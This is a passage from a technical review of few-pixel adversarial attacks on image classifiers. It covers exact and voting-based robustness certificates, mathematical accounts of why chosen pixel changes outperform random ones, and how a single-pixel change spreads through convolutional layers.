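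The general version combines this with covering designs. Each case specifies a set of pixels and the minimum number of them that must change. If at most five pixels can change and at least two must be in the set, the bound adds the two largest contributions from inside the set to the three largest remaining ones from anywhere in the image. Before it starts, FocusBranch samples many cases to estimate which way of dividing the problem will be fastest.

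Deng and colleagues tested 13 networks with budgets of three to six pixels, using four graphics processors and a limit of 30 minutes per image (an hour for the largest network). They first removed every image with a known harmful change. FocusBranch certified 99.8% of the remaining cases for three pixels, 98.8% for four, 86.6% for five and 57% for six. These percentages measure how often the program finishes, but they are a poor measure of the networks' robustness because the most vulnerable images had already been removed.

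With five pixels, FocusBranch certified 641 of 740 cases, compared with 375 for the convex-hull method and 100 for CoVerD. Much of its lead on convolutional networks comes from running many checks in parallel. When Deng and colleagues turned off all parallel processing, FocusBranch certified 140 cases on convolutional networks, fewer than the convex-hull method's 155. On fully connected networks, it still certified more, with 292 cases compared with 197.

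Fixing the positions of only some of the altered pixels gains little, probably because a convolutional filter takes input from only a small patch of the image. A bound may therefore depend on just a few pixels, and if even one altered pixel can be anywhere, the worst case places it among those few.

The same experiments show that a certificate's reliability depends on the software that produces it. An established verification library, auto_LiRPA, reported some images as safe although other programs had already found harmful changes to them. The mathematics was sound, but Deng and colleagues traced the fault to code that assumed pixel values between 0 and 1, while their networks could take rescaled values. Running strong attacks on certified images can catch such mistakes with little effort.

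### How many images are completely robust

Adding the removed images back gives a count of all correctly classified ones. The table does this for five convolutional networks, with 100 test images each. The one-pixel counts come from Calzone and the others from FocusBranch. Where a cell gives a range, the lower number counts only the images with a certificate, and the upper number also includes the undecided ones.

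| Network | Correctly classified | 1 pixel | 3 pixels | 4 pixels | 5 pixels | 6 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small | 98 | 95 | 87 | 81 | 69–73 | 49–64 |
| MNIST, small, adversarially trained | 94 | 93 | 84 | 74 | 67 | 55–62 |
| MNIST, medium, adversarially trained | 99 | 94 | 90 | 85 | 72–76 | 41–68 |
| Fashion-MNIST, small, adversarially trained | 83 | 75 | 66 | 58 | 34–49 | 18–45 |
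| Fashion-MNIST, medium, adversarially trained | 86 | 83 | 68 | 54–60 | 32–54 | 4–47 |

On these networks, each certificate took an average of 8 to 17 seconds for three pixels and 2 to 10 minutes for six.

For an image with a certificate, random and optimised changes both have a success rate of zero, so they can differ only on the other images. With one altered pixel, they can differ on three of the 98 digits that the first MNIST network classified correctly. With six, they can differ on at least a third of those digits and at most half. Allowing more altered pixels therefore increases both the number of images on which a search can succeed and the number of changes to search through.

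The two small MNIST networks have the same number of neurons, but only one was trained to resist faint changes to all pixels. This training made no clear difference to the share of robust images, which was 89% for both networks with three pixels changed and a little over 70% for both with five. But it shortened the average proof for five pixels from 134 seconds to 49.

On CIFAR-10, the evidence comes from one small, adversarially trained network that classified 70 of 100 images correctly. Calzone showed that 61 of those 70 withstand every possible one-pixel change. For three-pixel changes, the convex-hull method certified five of nine images and found harmful changes to the other four. The standard CIFAR-10 network in the attack experiments kept only about 21% robust accuracy against three-pixel changes. The two results do not conflict, because that network was much larger and trained differently.

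Nobody has produced exact certificates of this kind for networks of the size used in practice. The largest network in these tests has 34,688 neurons. On that network, FocusBranch certified eight of the nine correctly classified images against three altered pixels, in 13 minutes on average, and ran out of time on the ninth. A ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 has roughly half a million neurons, and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet about 11 million. Larger images also have more combinations of pixels to check. A 224×224 photograph has about a billion times as many sets of five pixels as an MNIST digit. No useful lower limit on robustness is known for networks like these ResNets.

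### Certificates from a vote

A different approach is to change the classifier so that a proof becomes easy. *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) uses many copies of an image, each of which keeps only a few randomly chosen pixels. A network labels every copy, and the most common label becomes the classifier's output. If an attacker alters only a few pixels, most copies contain none of them, so the labels of those copies do not change.

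The network must distinguish a missing pixel from a black one, so Levine and Feizi represent each grey value s by the pair (s, 1 − s). Black is then (0, 1), white is (1, 0) and a missing pixel is (0, 0). They train the network on images with missing pixels because its inputs will always have pixels missing.

Suppose the image has d pixels, each copy keeps m of them, and the attacker alters k. There are C(d, m) ways to choose the kept pixels, and C(d − k, m) of these avoid every altered pixel. The chance that a copy contains no altered pixel is therefore

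C(d − k, m) / C(d, m).

On MNIST, with 45 of 784 pixels kept and 8 altered, the same chance can be worked out one altered pixel at a time. The first is missing from the copy with probability 739/784, the second is then missing with probability 738/783, and so on:

739/784 × 738/783 × … × 732/777 ≈ 0.62.

At most 38% of the votes can change. In the worst case, the attacker takes all of these votes from the winning class. The winner still has a majority if it started with more than 50% + 38% = 88% of the votes.

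This formula also limits how many altered pixels the method can certify against. With 45 pixels kept, 12 altered pixels would affect about 51% of the copies, so even a unanimous vote cannot guarantee that the prediction withstands changes to more than 11. Keeping fewer pixels raises this limit but gives the network less information. Levine and Feizi found that accuracy on MNIST fell from about 97% with 45 pixels kept to about 32% with five.

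A program cannot count the votes of all possible copies, so it estimates the shares from a random sample. The certificate therefore holds only with high probability, whereas Calzone and its successors give a definite answer. Taking more samples can raise that probability. The vote also makes each classification much slower, because the network has to label many copies of every image.

Levine and Feizi certified more than half of the MNIST test images against any change to eight pixels when they kept 45 pixels of each image. A concurrent method that added random noise instead of removing pixels reached four pixels. On ImageNet, the median certificate was 16 pixels for Levine and Feizi's method and one pixel for the noise method.

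The voting classifier is probably more robust than its certificates guarantee. When Levine and Feizi attacked it on MNIST, it withstood changes to 31 pixels in the median case, compared with 22 for the best earlier defence, but lost about 2.3 percentage points of accuracy. For a typical digit, the smallest harmful change is therefore between nine pixels and the low thirties, and a stronger attack might lower the upper figure.

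*Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) presents a later method, which certifies that the correct class stays among the k classes with the most votes, even if it no longer comes first. "Almost tight" means that the certified number of pixels is close to the largest that this kind of argument can guarantee. The paper also compares this method with converting a certificate for L2 distance into one for pixels, which is wasteful. Five colour pixels can each change by 1 in all three values, so the L2 certificate has to rule out errors on every image within a distance of √15, or about 3.9, including countless images in which every pixel has changed slightly.

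Voting is so far the only one of these approaches to give certificates on ImageNet. Its median certificate covers changes to 16 pixels, which is substantial given that the strongest attacks reduce an ordinary ResNet-50 to about 17% robust accuracy by changing up to 20 pixels. The guarantee covers only the voting classifier and does not protect the same network when it classifies complete photographs directly.

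## Mathematical explanations of the gap between random and optimised changes

Changing a few chosen pixels can disrupt even a linear classifier far more than changing the same number of random pixels. Most mathematical work on this gap starts from linear classifiers. It remains uncertain how closely a trained network resembles a linear classifier when only a few pixels change.

### A classifier that only adds

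A linear classifier multiplies each pixel value by a fixed weight, adds the products to get a score, and takes the label from the score's sign. In one example, a grey image has 1,024 pixels, the weights come from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), and any pixel can move up or down by 1. Changing a pixel then shifts the score by the size of its weight.

If someone changes five random pixels in random directions, some of the changes raise the score and others lower it. They partly cancel, so the total shift has a standard deviation of √5, or about 2.2. Someone who knows the weights would instead change the five pixels with the largest weights, which are typically between 2.8 and 3.5 in size, each in the direction that lowers the score. Together, these changes lower the score by about 15.

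If the score starts at 10 and an error occurs below zero, changing the best five pixels easily causes an error, while changing five random pixels does so only about once in 250,000 tries.

Part of the advantage of optimised changes comes from choosing the direction of each change, which prevents cancellation. For five random pixels, this raises the shift only from 2.2 to about 4. Choosing the pixels as well raises it from 4 to 15, so a few-pixel attack on a linear classifier succeeds mostly because a few weights are unusually large. When all 1,024 pixels may change, there are no pixels to choose, and choosing the directions alone raises the shift from 32 to about 817. This is the accumulation that Goodfellow and colleagues described for faint changes.

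A larger image gives the attacker more weights to choose from, but the benefit grows slowly. When the number of pixels rises from 1,024 to 50,176, the sum of the best five weights rises only from about 15 to about 20. The typical size of the whole score grows sevenfold, because it rises with the square root of the number of pixels. An attacker must therefore change more pixels to reverse the label of a larger image, although those pixels make up a smaller share of the image.

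### Random directions and random subspaces

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, turned this kind of reasoning into theorems about L2 distance. They compared the shortest change that alters a label with the shortest one available to an attacker who may use only some directions. If the attacker gets m random directions and may combine them freely, the permitted changes form a random m-dimensional subspace. For an image with d values, the result is approximately

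shortest change within the subspace ≈ √(d/m) × shortest change overall.

The score of a linear classifier falls fastest along one direction, given by the weights. A random m-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional input space contains on average a share m/d of the squared length of the weight vector. Within the subspace the score therefore falls only √(m/d) times as fast, so a change has to be √(d/m) times as long to lower the score by the same amount.

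A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so an attacker limited to a single random direction (m = 1) needs a change about 55 times as long as the shortest one. For a 224×224 colour photograph, the factor is about 388. The factor shrinks quickly as the attacker gets more directions. With 1% of the dimensions, chosen at random, it is ten, and a change of that length may still be too faint to notice.

For a single CIFAR-10 pixel, m = 3 and the factor is √(3,072/3) = 32.

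That figure is very uncertain, even for a linear classifier. With 250 or more dimensions and one pair of classes, the theorem guarantees that the true factor lies within about 15% of √(d/m) at least 90% of the time. With three dimensions, the same formulas guarantee only that it lies between about 14 and 143.

Neural networks also have curved boundaries between classes. Fawzi and colleagues described the curvature by the size of the balls that fit against the boundary from either side, which can be any size if the boundary is flat but must be small if it bends sharply. They proved that the √(d/m) rule still holds, with slightly looser constants, if the boundary is flat enough. For m = 3 on CIFAR-10, the balls must have a radius about 100,000 times the distance from the image to the boundary. Curvature is hard to estimate in so many dimensions, so instead of estimating it, Fawzi and colleagues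 plotted two-dimensional slices of the boundary, which looked almost straight except where three classes met.

Their direct tests are more convincing. For 1,000 images per network, they searched for the shortest harmful change in random subspaces and divided its length by the predicted one. The average ratio was between 1.00 and 1.10 for two small convolutional networks, on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and two larger ones on ImageNet. The smallest subspaces had one hundredth of the image's dimensions. A single CIFAR-10 pixel has only one 1,024th of them, so applying the rule to one-pixel changes means extrapolating tenfold.

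*Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, a review by Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), describes a similar pattern in slices through the space of images. The decision boundary looks far from an image in most slices along random directions, but it is very close to the same image in the direction that an attack finds.

### Pixels are not random subspaces

The factor of 32 is an average over all orientations of a three-dimensional subspace. But a pixel's red, green and blue values correspond to three fixed axes, and a network may depend heavily on some pixels and hardly at all on others.

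Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, worked out how much this matters for a linear classifier. One of their noise models limits the L1 size of a change, which is the sum of the absolute changes to all values. Random noise of this kind concentrates in relatively few values and looks somewhat like salt-and-pepper noise. The smallest harmful L1 change puts everything into the single value with the largest weight. Up to constants, random noise has to be larger than that by a factor of

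d × (largest weight) / (length of the weight vector).

If all d = 3,072 weights of a CIFAR-10 classifier have equal size, the gap between random and optimised changes is a factor of √d, or about 55. If only one weight is non-zero, the factor is 3,072. If the weights are normally distributed, it is about √(2d ln d), or 222. The gap can therefore differ by a factor of more than 50 for images of the same size, depending only on how evenly the classifier spreads its weight over the pixels. With L2 distance and random directions, the gap is a factor of about 55 in all three cases.

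Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) ran a test with actual pixel axes in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*. They picked random colour values in each image and used a gradient attack to optimise changes to only those values. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the success rate with a limit ε on the L2 size of the change depended almost entirely on ε√(m/d), where m is the number of values the attack could change. So the rule of Fawzi and colleagues also works for randomly chosen pixel values, at least on average. With ImageNet images and an L-infinity limit, the success rate fell substantially only once the attack could change less than about 10% of the values.

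For L-infinity limits, the corresponding quantity is ε × m/d. If this rule extended to a single pixel, letting an attacker choose any colour for one random CIFAR-10 pixel would be about as harmful as letting every value in the image change by 1/1,024, a quarter of one step on the usual 0–255 scale. Such a small change would rarely cause an error. But Godfrey and colleagues found that the rule partly fails for L1 limits, where the most effective change to a linear classifier's input alters a single value. Few-pixel attacks similarly concentrate their changes, and they also optimise the positions.

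Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, show a CIFAR-10 image with an error at an L2 distance of 0.159. If the network is roughly linear around this image, a pixel with the average share of the squared gradient (1/1,024) would have to move 32 times as far, or 5.1, to change the label alone. A pixel whose three values lie between 0 and 1 can move by at most √3, or 1.73, so it would need at least 8.6 times the average share to cause an error alone.

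If the gradient's entries were independent normal numbers, at most about one pixel in 100,000 would have that much influence, so only one image in a hundred at this distance from the boundary would contain such a pixel. At half the distance, up to one pixel in eleven would have enough influence. The number of such pixels therefore depends very strongly on the distance from the boundary, which fits the evidence that one-pixel errors cluster on certain images.

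Su and colleagues found one-pixel changes that caused errors on 22.6% to 35.2% of the original CIFAR-10 test images. A linear model can explain rates this high only if many images lie closer to a boundary than 0.159, or if the networks depend on a few pixels much more than they would with random weights. Large colour changes may also have effects that the gradient does not predict. The poor match between gradients and true effects in the few-pixel attack experiments suggests that such effects are at least part of the explanation.

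### Random networks with many layers

The results so far concern L2 or L1 distance. De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2018), in *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions*, counted changed inputs directly. They studied untrained networks whose weights are drawn at random from a normal distribution. Each network takes n bits, each −1 or +1, and the sign of its single output φ gives one of two labels. The networks are fully connected, so every neuron takes input from the whole previous layer. Like most image classifiers, they are ReLU networks, which replace negative numbers with zero between layers.

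When the layers are very wide, each output is a sum of a huge number of small random terms. The outputs for different inputs then follow a joint normal distribution, and the correlation between two outputs depends only on how many bits the inputs share. De Palma and colleagues proved two theorems in this limit:

- The nearest input with a different label is, on average, at least √(n/(2π ln n)) flips away.
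- If someone flips random bits one after another, never the same one twice, the average number of flips before the label changes is proportional to n. Simulations put it at about n/3.

For 784 bits, the size of an MNIST image, that is 4.3 chosen flips against about 259 random ones. For 50,176 bits it is about 27 against 16,600. The gap widens from a factor of 60 to about 600, while the share of bits an attacker must flip falls from 0.55% to 0.05%.

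De Palma and colleagues explain the two formulas with a rough calculation. If the output is scaled so that its typical size is 1, flipping one bit changes φ by a random amount with a variance of about 4/n. The standard deviation is then about 2/√n, which is 0.071 for n = 784.

The changes from random flips partly cancel. If they are independent, the variance of the total change after h flips is 4h/n. The total change therefore reaches a typical size of 1 when h = n/4, which is 196 flips for n = 784.

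An attacker can instead choose the best of the n available flips. The most extreme of n independent normal numbers is about √(2 ln n) standard deviations from the mean, so the best flip lowers the output by about

(2/√n) × √(2 ln n) = √(8 ln n / n).

For n = 784, the first optimised flip lowers the output by 0.26. If each further flip works as well as the first, h flips lower the output by 0.26h, and the label changes after about √(n/(8 ln n)), or 3.8, flips. This rough calculation gives 196 random flips against 3.8 optimised ones. The more accurate figures, from the theorem and simulations, are 259 and 4.3.

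The effect of random flips grows with the square root of their number, whereas the effect of chosen flips grows in direct proportion to it, as in the linear classifier. A linear classifier with normally distributed random weights also gives the same leading formula for the distance to the nearest error, √(n/(2π ln n)). The layers of a random network may make its boundary more complicated, but they do not bring the nearest error any closer at this level of approximation.

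A linear classifier with equal weights, which reports whether most of 1,024 random bits are positive, needs about 13 flips on average to change its answer, compared with about five when the weights are normally distributed. Searching for the most influential bit doesn't help an attacker when every bit has the same influence.

The distance to the nearest error varies widely around its average. It is proportional to the size of the output, which works like the margin, and many inputs have outputs close to zero. De Palma and colleagues tested every single-bit flip on small random networks and found that one flip was enough to change the classification for 45% of inputs with 50 bits, 38% with 100 and 29% with 150. Their formula predicts 42%, 33% and 29% for these sizes, and 15% for 784 bits. A typical distance of four or five flips is therefore compatible with one flip being enough for a fair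 number of inputs.

With some other activation functions, such as the hyperbolic tangent, the distance grows with n in the same way, but for certain weight settings it can shrink exponentially as layers are added.

De Palma and colleagues then trained 400 small networks to tell odd digits from even ones in MNIST images converted to pure black and white. The networks reached 98.8% accuracy on test images. To estimate how few pixel flips would change a network's answer, they repeatedly flipped the pixel that moved the output most towards zero. On random bit patterns, this took about the 4.3 flips that the theory predicts. It took 10.47 flips on average for correctly classified test images and 2.30 for misclassified ones. These counts come from 20 networks with a shorter training run. The true distances may be slightly smaller, because the search picks the best pixel at each step and never revisits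 earlier choices.

Training therefore moved real digits away from the boundary, to about twice the distance of random patterns. The experiment did not measure random flips on trained networks, so it does not show whether the theory's prediction for random flips still holds after training. The n/3 figure is doubtful as a general rule, because in the camera simulation by Cavey and colleagues, five random white pixels lowered a trained MNIST network's accuracy by about 45 percentage points.

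### Convolution, pooling and real pixel values

*Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks* (De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd, 2020) extended the theory to most of the components of modern image classifiers, including convolutional layers, pooling by addition, and skip connections, which add the output of an earlier layer to that of a later one. The extended theory allows inputs to be real numbers instead of bits, but it still assumes random weights and very wide layers.

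For an image with n values of ordinary size, the L1 distance to the nearest boundary is, with high probability, at least of order √n, up to logarithmic factors. The L2 distance to the boundary in any direction fixed in advance is also at least of order √n. The smallest L2 change that crosses the boundary can have a length that does not grow with n, so a random direction again requires a change about √n times as long as the best direction does.

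L1 distance is useful because the number of altered pixels limits it. If values lie between 0 and 1, changing k colour pixels gives an L1 distance of at most 3k. A guarantee that no error lies within an L1 distance of 30 would therefore mean that no change to fewer than ten pixels could cause an error.

The guarantee is far weaker. For a CIFAR-10 image with every value at its maximum, and a network that does not shrink its grids, the formula gives an L1 distance of about 0.04 at 90% confidence. A single colour value can change by up to 1, so the theorem does not exclude errors from changing one pixel, or even from a modest change to one colour value. De Palma and colleagues acknowledge that the constants are not sharp. The result is useful for showing how the distance grows with image size.

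Experiments support that growth rate. On random networks with skip connections, the median L1 distance to an error grew roughly as √n, and the L2 distance stayed roughly constant. Training hardly changed the L1 distance on MNIST digits, but on CIFAR-10 images it reduced the distance to about a third of its value in random networks.

De Palma and colleagues suggest that the uniform background of MNIST makes it easier for a network to keep the digits far from any decision boundary. They also note that the CIFAR-10 networks had overfitted, with accuracy 16.3 percentage points higher on training images than on test images, and may have relied on noise-like details. In either case, a theory of random networks overestimates the robustness of trained CIFAR-10 networks.

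### As many coordinates as classes

Shamir, Safran and colleagues (2019) argue in *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* that a network with m classes can be made to switch from any label to any other by changing about m input values, however many values the image has. That would be about ten values for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and about a thousand for ImageNet.

In a simpler case, flat boundaries cut the space of inputs into cells. Twenty boundaries can create more than a million cells, one for each combination of sides. Changing one value moves the input relative to all twenty boundaries at once, towards some and away from others. If the input moves towards the target cell's side of every boundary, a large enough change will reach that cell. An attacker who changes only one value is likely to find such a value only if there are about a million to choose from. Changing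 two values lets the attacker also vary their proportions, so a few hundred to choose from are likely to be enough.

The argument for neural networks relies on the fact that a ReLU network is piecewise linear. Its input space consists of many regions, and within each one the outputs are weighted sums of the inputs. The attack works as follows:

1. Take the image x and any image y with the desired label, and draw a straight line between them.
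2. Record the m class scores at every point on the line. They trace a path from the scores of x to the scores of y.
3. Go back to x and choose any m input values. Freeze all the others.
4. Within the current region, m inputs now control m scores through an m×m table of weights. If the table is invertible, exactly one direction of change in the chosen inputs moves the scores along the path.
5. Follow that direction to the edge of the region, compute the new table and continue until the scores equal those of y.

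The process may change the chosen m values thousands of times, but it never changes any others, so the final image differs from x in at most m places. No similar argument works for L2 distance, because many small steps can add up to a large change.

The procedure can get stuck at the edge of a region if the direction it must follow after crossing leads back across the edge. It can also take ever smaller steps towards a point short of the target. Shamir and colleagues deal with both problems by allowing one more input value to change, which gives the procedure some freedom to go around the obstacle.

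They tested the method on an MNIST network with a single hidden layer of 256 neurons and 95.72% accuracy. Using the 11 pixels that vary most across the training images, they changed a "7" into each of the other nine digits and reproduced the full set of target scores almost exactly. Many of the 1,000 runs failed, but some succeeded for each target digit. The method found no solution with ten pixels.

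The argument's main weakness is that it allows input values of any size. Shamir and colleagues acknowledge that it does not apply directly to images, whose values have fixed limits. The argument therefore does not show whether changing a few pixels in a real image can cause an error before those pixels reach black or white.

Random and chosen changes also differ much less when pixel values are unlimited. Shamir and colleagues' method can, in theory, use any set of m input values, so the choice of pixels hardly matters. When Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan set random CIFAR-10 pixels to values far outside the valid range, almost 80% of the pixels they tried caused an error. Shamir and colleagues' argument may explain why a small set of pixels can control a network's output, but not why most random changes within the valid range are harmless.

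The assumption that the table of weights is invertible is also doubtful for some networks. Shamir and colleagues point out that a random table of real numbers is almost never singular (impossible to invert), but the table in a trained ReLU network is not random. If an input affects only neurons whose output is currently zero, its column in the table is all zeros. This can easily happen in a convolutional network, where a pixel reaches only a few patches at first and max pooling may then discard its contribution. The assumption was more likely to hold in the test network, which was fully connected, with 256 hidden neurons and ten classes.

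The number of classes also does not predict how many changes an ordinary attack needs. On an ImageNet network with 1,000 classes, σ-zero needed to change only five colour values in the median image. Any wrong label counted as success for that attack, whereas Shamir and colleagues set out to reproduce all 1,000 scores of another image. That is much harder than causing an error, so their figure of about m values is little help in estimating the fewest changes that cause one.

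### From errors under noise to errors nearby

If random noise causes even occasional errors, the classifier must mislabel some inputs around the image. Ford and colleagues examined how close to the image those inputs must be.

For a linear classifier, the error rate under Gaussian noise determines the distance exactly. Suppose noise with a standard deviation of σ = 0.1 in each value causes an error 1% of the time. A normal distribution has 1% of its probability beyond 2.33 standard deviations, so the boundary must lie at a distance of 2.33 × 0.1, or about 0.23. In general, with Φ⁻¹ for the inverse of the normal distribution function and μ for the error rate,

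distance = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ).

The formula does not include d, the number of values in the image, but the typical length of the noise, σ√d, grows with it. For CIFAR-10 this length is 0.1 × √3,072, or 5.54. A 1% error rate under random changes of this length therefore implies an error at a distance of 0.23, about 24 times closer.

Ford and colleagues then tested trained networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each image, they found the noise level that caused a 1% error rate and compared it with the distance to the nearest error that a gradient attack could find. For most images, the relationship between the two was close to the linear prediction. They concluded that these errors are no nearer than one should expect from the networks' performance under noise.

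One of their ImageNet examples fits the linear formula less well. Noise with a typical length of 31.4 made the network label a photograph "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time. From that rate, the formula predicts that the nearest poodle error is at a distance of 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189. However, an attack that accepted any wrong label found "indri", a species of lemur, at only 0.024. For the formula to explain that error, noise would have to produce the label "indri" about 38% of the time.

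The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality applies to decision boundaries of any shape. If Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ causes errors at a rate μ below one half, at least half of the noisy images lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. If the boundary is flat, exactly half do. The bound is for the noisy images and does not limit the distance from the original photograph to the nearest error.

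Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, compared ordinary test errors with errors found by attacks, using an artificial visual task whose true class boundary they knew. With nearly unlimited training data, the ordinary test errors lay close to that boundary, on images that people also found difficult. Attacks found errors almost everywhere, including on easy images. When the attacks were restricted to images that the task could produce, about 90% of these errors disappeared. A low error rate on ordinary images is therefore poor evidence about the errors an attack will find just outside the set of such images. This limits how far the argument of Ford and colleagues extends to clean images, but does not contradict it, because they measured errors on noisy images.

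### The same argument with pixels

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) gives a version of the argument that counts altered pixels instead of measuring L2 distance. It relies on concentration of measure, which means that most points in a high-dimensional space tend to lie near any set that is not extremely small.

Assume that an image has n independent pixels, and that the classifier is wrong on 1% of all images drawn this way. Let f be the number of pixels that someone must change to turn an image into one of the misclassified ones. Changing one pixel changes f by at most 1. For any such function with mean a, McDiarmid's inequality gives

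P(f ≤ a − b) ≤ e^(−2b²/n).

Now set b = a. The left side becomes the probability that f is zero, which is the 1% error rate. So 0.01 ≤ e^(−2a²/n), and rearranging gives

a ≤ √(n ln(100) / 2).

For n = 1,024, the right side is 48.6. On average, an image is therefore within about 49 pixel changes of an error, whatever the classifier. The corresponding inequality for unusually large values of f shows that at least 99% of images are within about 97 changes.

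This is a real limit on robustness, since 49 pixels are less than 5% of the image. But the strongest attacks on a standard CIFAR-10 network change only a handful of pixels. The classifier would have to be wrong on 95% of images for this argument to guarantee an average distance of at most five pixels, and on 99.8% for it to guarantee at most one.

A sharper proof would not lower the guaranteed distance much. Suppose that each of the 1,024 pixels is black or white with equal probability, and that a classifier errs only on images with at least 549 white pixels, which are about 1% of all images. An average image has 512 white pixels, so it is about 37 changes away from an error. So no theorem that uses only the error rate and the independence of the pixels can guarantee an average distance below 37. If errors lie within one or five pixel changes, the cause must be something more specific, such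 as a narrow margin or a few pixels with unusual influence.

The assumption of independent pixels is also false for photographs, in which neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours. Mahloujifar and colleagues leave open whether natural images show the same kind of concentration. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) adds that an efficient algorithm can find the nearby errors in settings where the theory applies, but it does not rule out robust classifiers for images.

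The argument does apply to noise that alters each pixel independently. Suppose that such noise changes a tenth of the pixels in one CIFAR-10 photograph and causes an error 1% of the time. The noisy versions are then, on average, at most 49 pixel changes away from an error. The clean photograph differs from a typical noisy version in about 102 pixels, so it follows only that an error lies within about 151 pixel changes of the clean photograph.

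## How the effect of one pixel spreads through the layers

The theories so far treat a network as a single function from pixels to scores, but other researchers have measured how a change spreads through the layers. A convolutional layer computes each output from a small patch of its input, so a one-pixel change first affects a few positions and then spreads to more of them layer by layer. By the last layers, it can cover much of the feature map, whether or not it changes the label.

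### How far one pixel can reach

A 3×3 filter that moves one pixel at a time covers any given pixel in nine of its placements, so one layer carries a change to a 3×3 patch of positions. Each further layer adds one position on every side. After L layers, a pixel can influence a patch of

(2L + 1) × (2L + 1)

positions, cut off at the edges of the image. For five layers that is 11×11, or 12% of the positions in a CIFAR-10 image. A pixel in the middle of the image can influence every position after 16 layers, and a corner pixel after 31. In a fully connected layer, by contrast, a local change immediately becomes many small changes across all the outputs, as *Layer-Specific Lipschitz Modulation for Fault-Tolerant Multimodal Representation Learning* (2026) points out.

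Counting backwards from an output value in the same way gives its receptive field, the patch of the image it depends on. *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* (2021) uses the example of three 3×3 layers, after which each output value has a 7×7 receptive field.

A pixel's influence is spread very unevenly within the patch of positions it can reach. After three layers, there are 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1 routes from the pixel to the seven positions along one row. Across both dimensions these numbers multiply, which gives 49 routes to the middle position and only one to each corner. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, proved that in simple networks with many layers the influence approaches a bell curve. The curve's width grows with the square root of the number of layers, more slowly than the patch's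 width, which grows linearly. With 15 layers of equal weights, a pixel can reach 31×31 positions, but about 92% of its influence falls on the central 13×13, less than a fifth of the area.

Luo and colleagues also trained a ResNet without pooling on CIFAR-10. Its theoretical receptive field was 74×74 pixels, more than twice the width of the image. Training considerably widened the area of pixels that had a noticeable effect on a central output, but this area still did not fill the image. Skip connections make the area smaller, and pooling or larger strides make it bigger.

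### What pooling and averaging do to a change

When 2×2 pooling follows each of three 3×3 convolutional layers, a 32×32 image shrinks to a 4×4 grid. A pixel away from the image's edge can then influence two or three positions along each side of that grid, or 25% to 56% of it, compared with 5% without pooling. Moving the filter two positions at a time (a stride of two) extends the reach in much the same way.

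The strength of the change depends partly on pooling. Max pooling passes on the full change in a response if that response is the largest in its block both before and after the change, and none of it if another response is larger both times. Average pooling over a 2×2 block always passes on a quarter of the change. Many ResNets end by averaging each grid over all its positions. If the last grid has 64 positions, a change of 1 in one position alters the average by 1/64, while the same change in a quarter of the positions alters it by 1/4. A change that has spread can therefore affect the scores more, if it has the same sign in most places.

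Training also adds some averaging. In *How deep convolutional neural networks lose spatial information with training*, Tomasini, Petrini and colleagues (2022) found that the filters in layers 2 to 6 of the network VGG11 became smoother during training on CIFAR-10, so these layers partly blend neighbouring positions. They then analysed simplified networks in which every filter is a plain average. At a stride of one, the brightness of a single lit pixel spreads through the layers in the same way as the probability distribution of a random walker's position. Moving the pixel by one position makes less difference in deeper layers. After k layers, the squared difference, relative to the size of the signal, is proportional to 1/k.

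Noise on many pixels grows instead. Suppose a layer adds up 64 random values with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Positive and negative values partly cancel, so the total is typically about 8 above or below zero. If an earlier step has replaced the negative values with zero, nothing cancels and the total is about 26. This may be one reason why noise on a tenth of the pixels does so much more damage than a change to one random pixel, where there are no other changes to add.

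### Propagation maps

Vargas and Su measured the spread in a trained ResNet for *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack*. Their propagation maps compare the outputs of each layer for an original image and for the same image with one altered pixel. If Fₖ(a, b) is the output of filter k at position (a, b), and F′ₖ(a, b) is the output for the altered image, the value of the map at that position is

max over k of |Fₖ(a, b) − F′ₖ(a, b)|.

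A second version of the map takes the average over the filters instead of the maximum. If one filter out of 64 changes by 6.4 and the others stay the same, the value is 6.4 in the first map and 0.1 in the second. Vargas and Su scaled the colours of each map to the layer's largest output for the original image, so a bright spot marks a change about as large as that output.

In one successful attack, which made the network label a CIFAR-10 image "automobile", the maximum map began as a small spot. It spread, sometimes growing stronger and sometimes fading slightly, and in the last layer the change strongly affected more than a quarter of the grid. The average map kept roughly the same strength throughout.

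Vargas and Su then moved altered pixels to positions where the attack failed. On a picture of a cat, the change faded until it was almost invisible in the last layer. On a picture of a horse, the change was at least as strong in the last layer as in the successful attack. The network still labelled the horse correctly, but its confidence fell from 99% to 52%. On a picture of an airplane, a similarly strong change lowered the confidence only from 100% to 99%.

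Confidence is a poor measure of how close these changes came to causing an error, because softmax compresses differences near 100%. If a single wrong class has nearly all the remaining probability, a confidence of p corresponds to a margin of ln(p / (1 − p)) between the raw scores. On that assumption, the horse's margin fell from 4.6 to 0.1, so the change nearly caused an error. The airplane's "100%" is rounded. If the true value was 99.999%, its margin fell from 11.5 to 4.6, a larger drop than the horse's. The airplane may have kept its label because it started with a large margin, rather than because the change had little effect on the scores.

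Of 1,000 attacks on the ResNet, 318 succeeded. The average size of the change in each layer was also very similar for successful and failed attacks. The main difference was that the failed changes tended to lie further from the centre of the image and were more evenly scattered.

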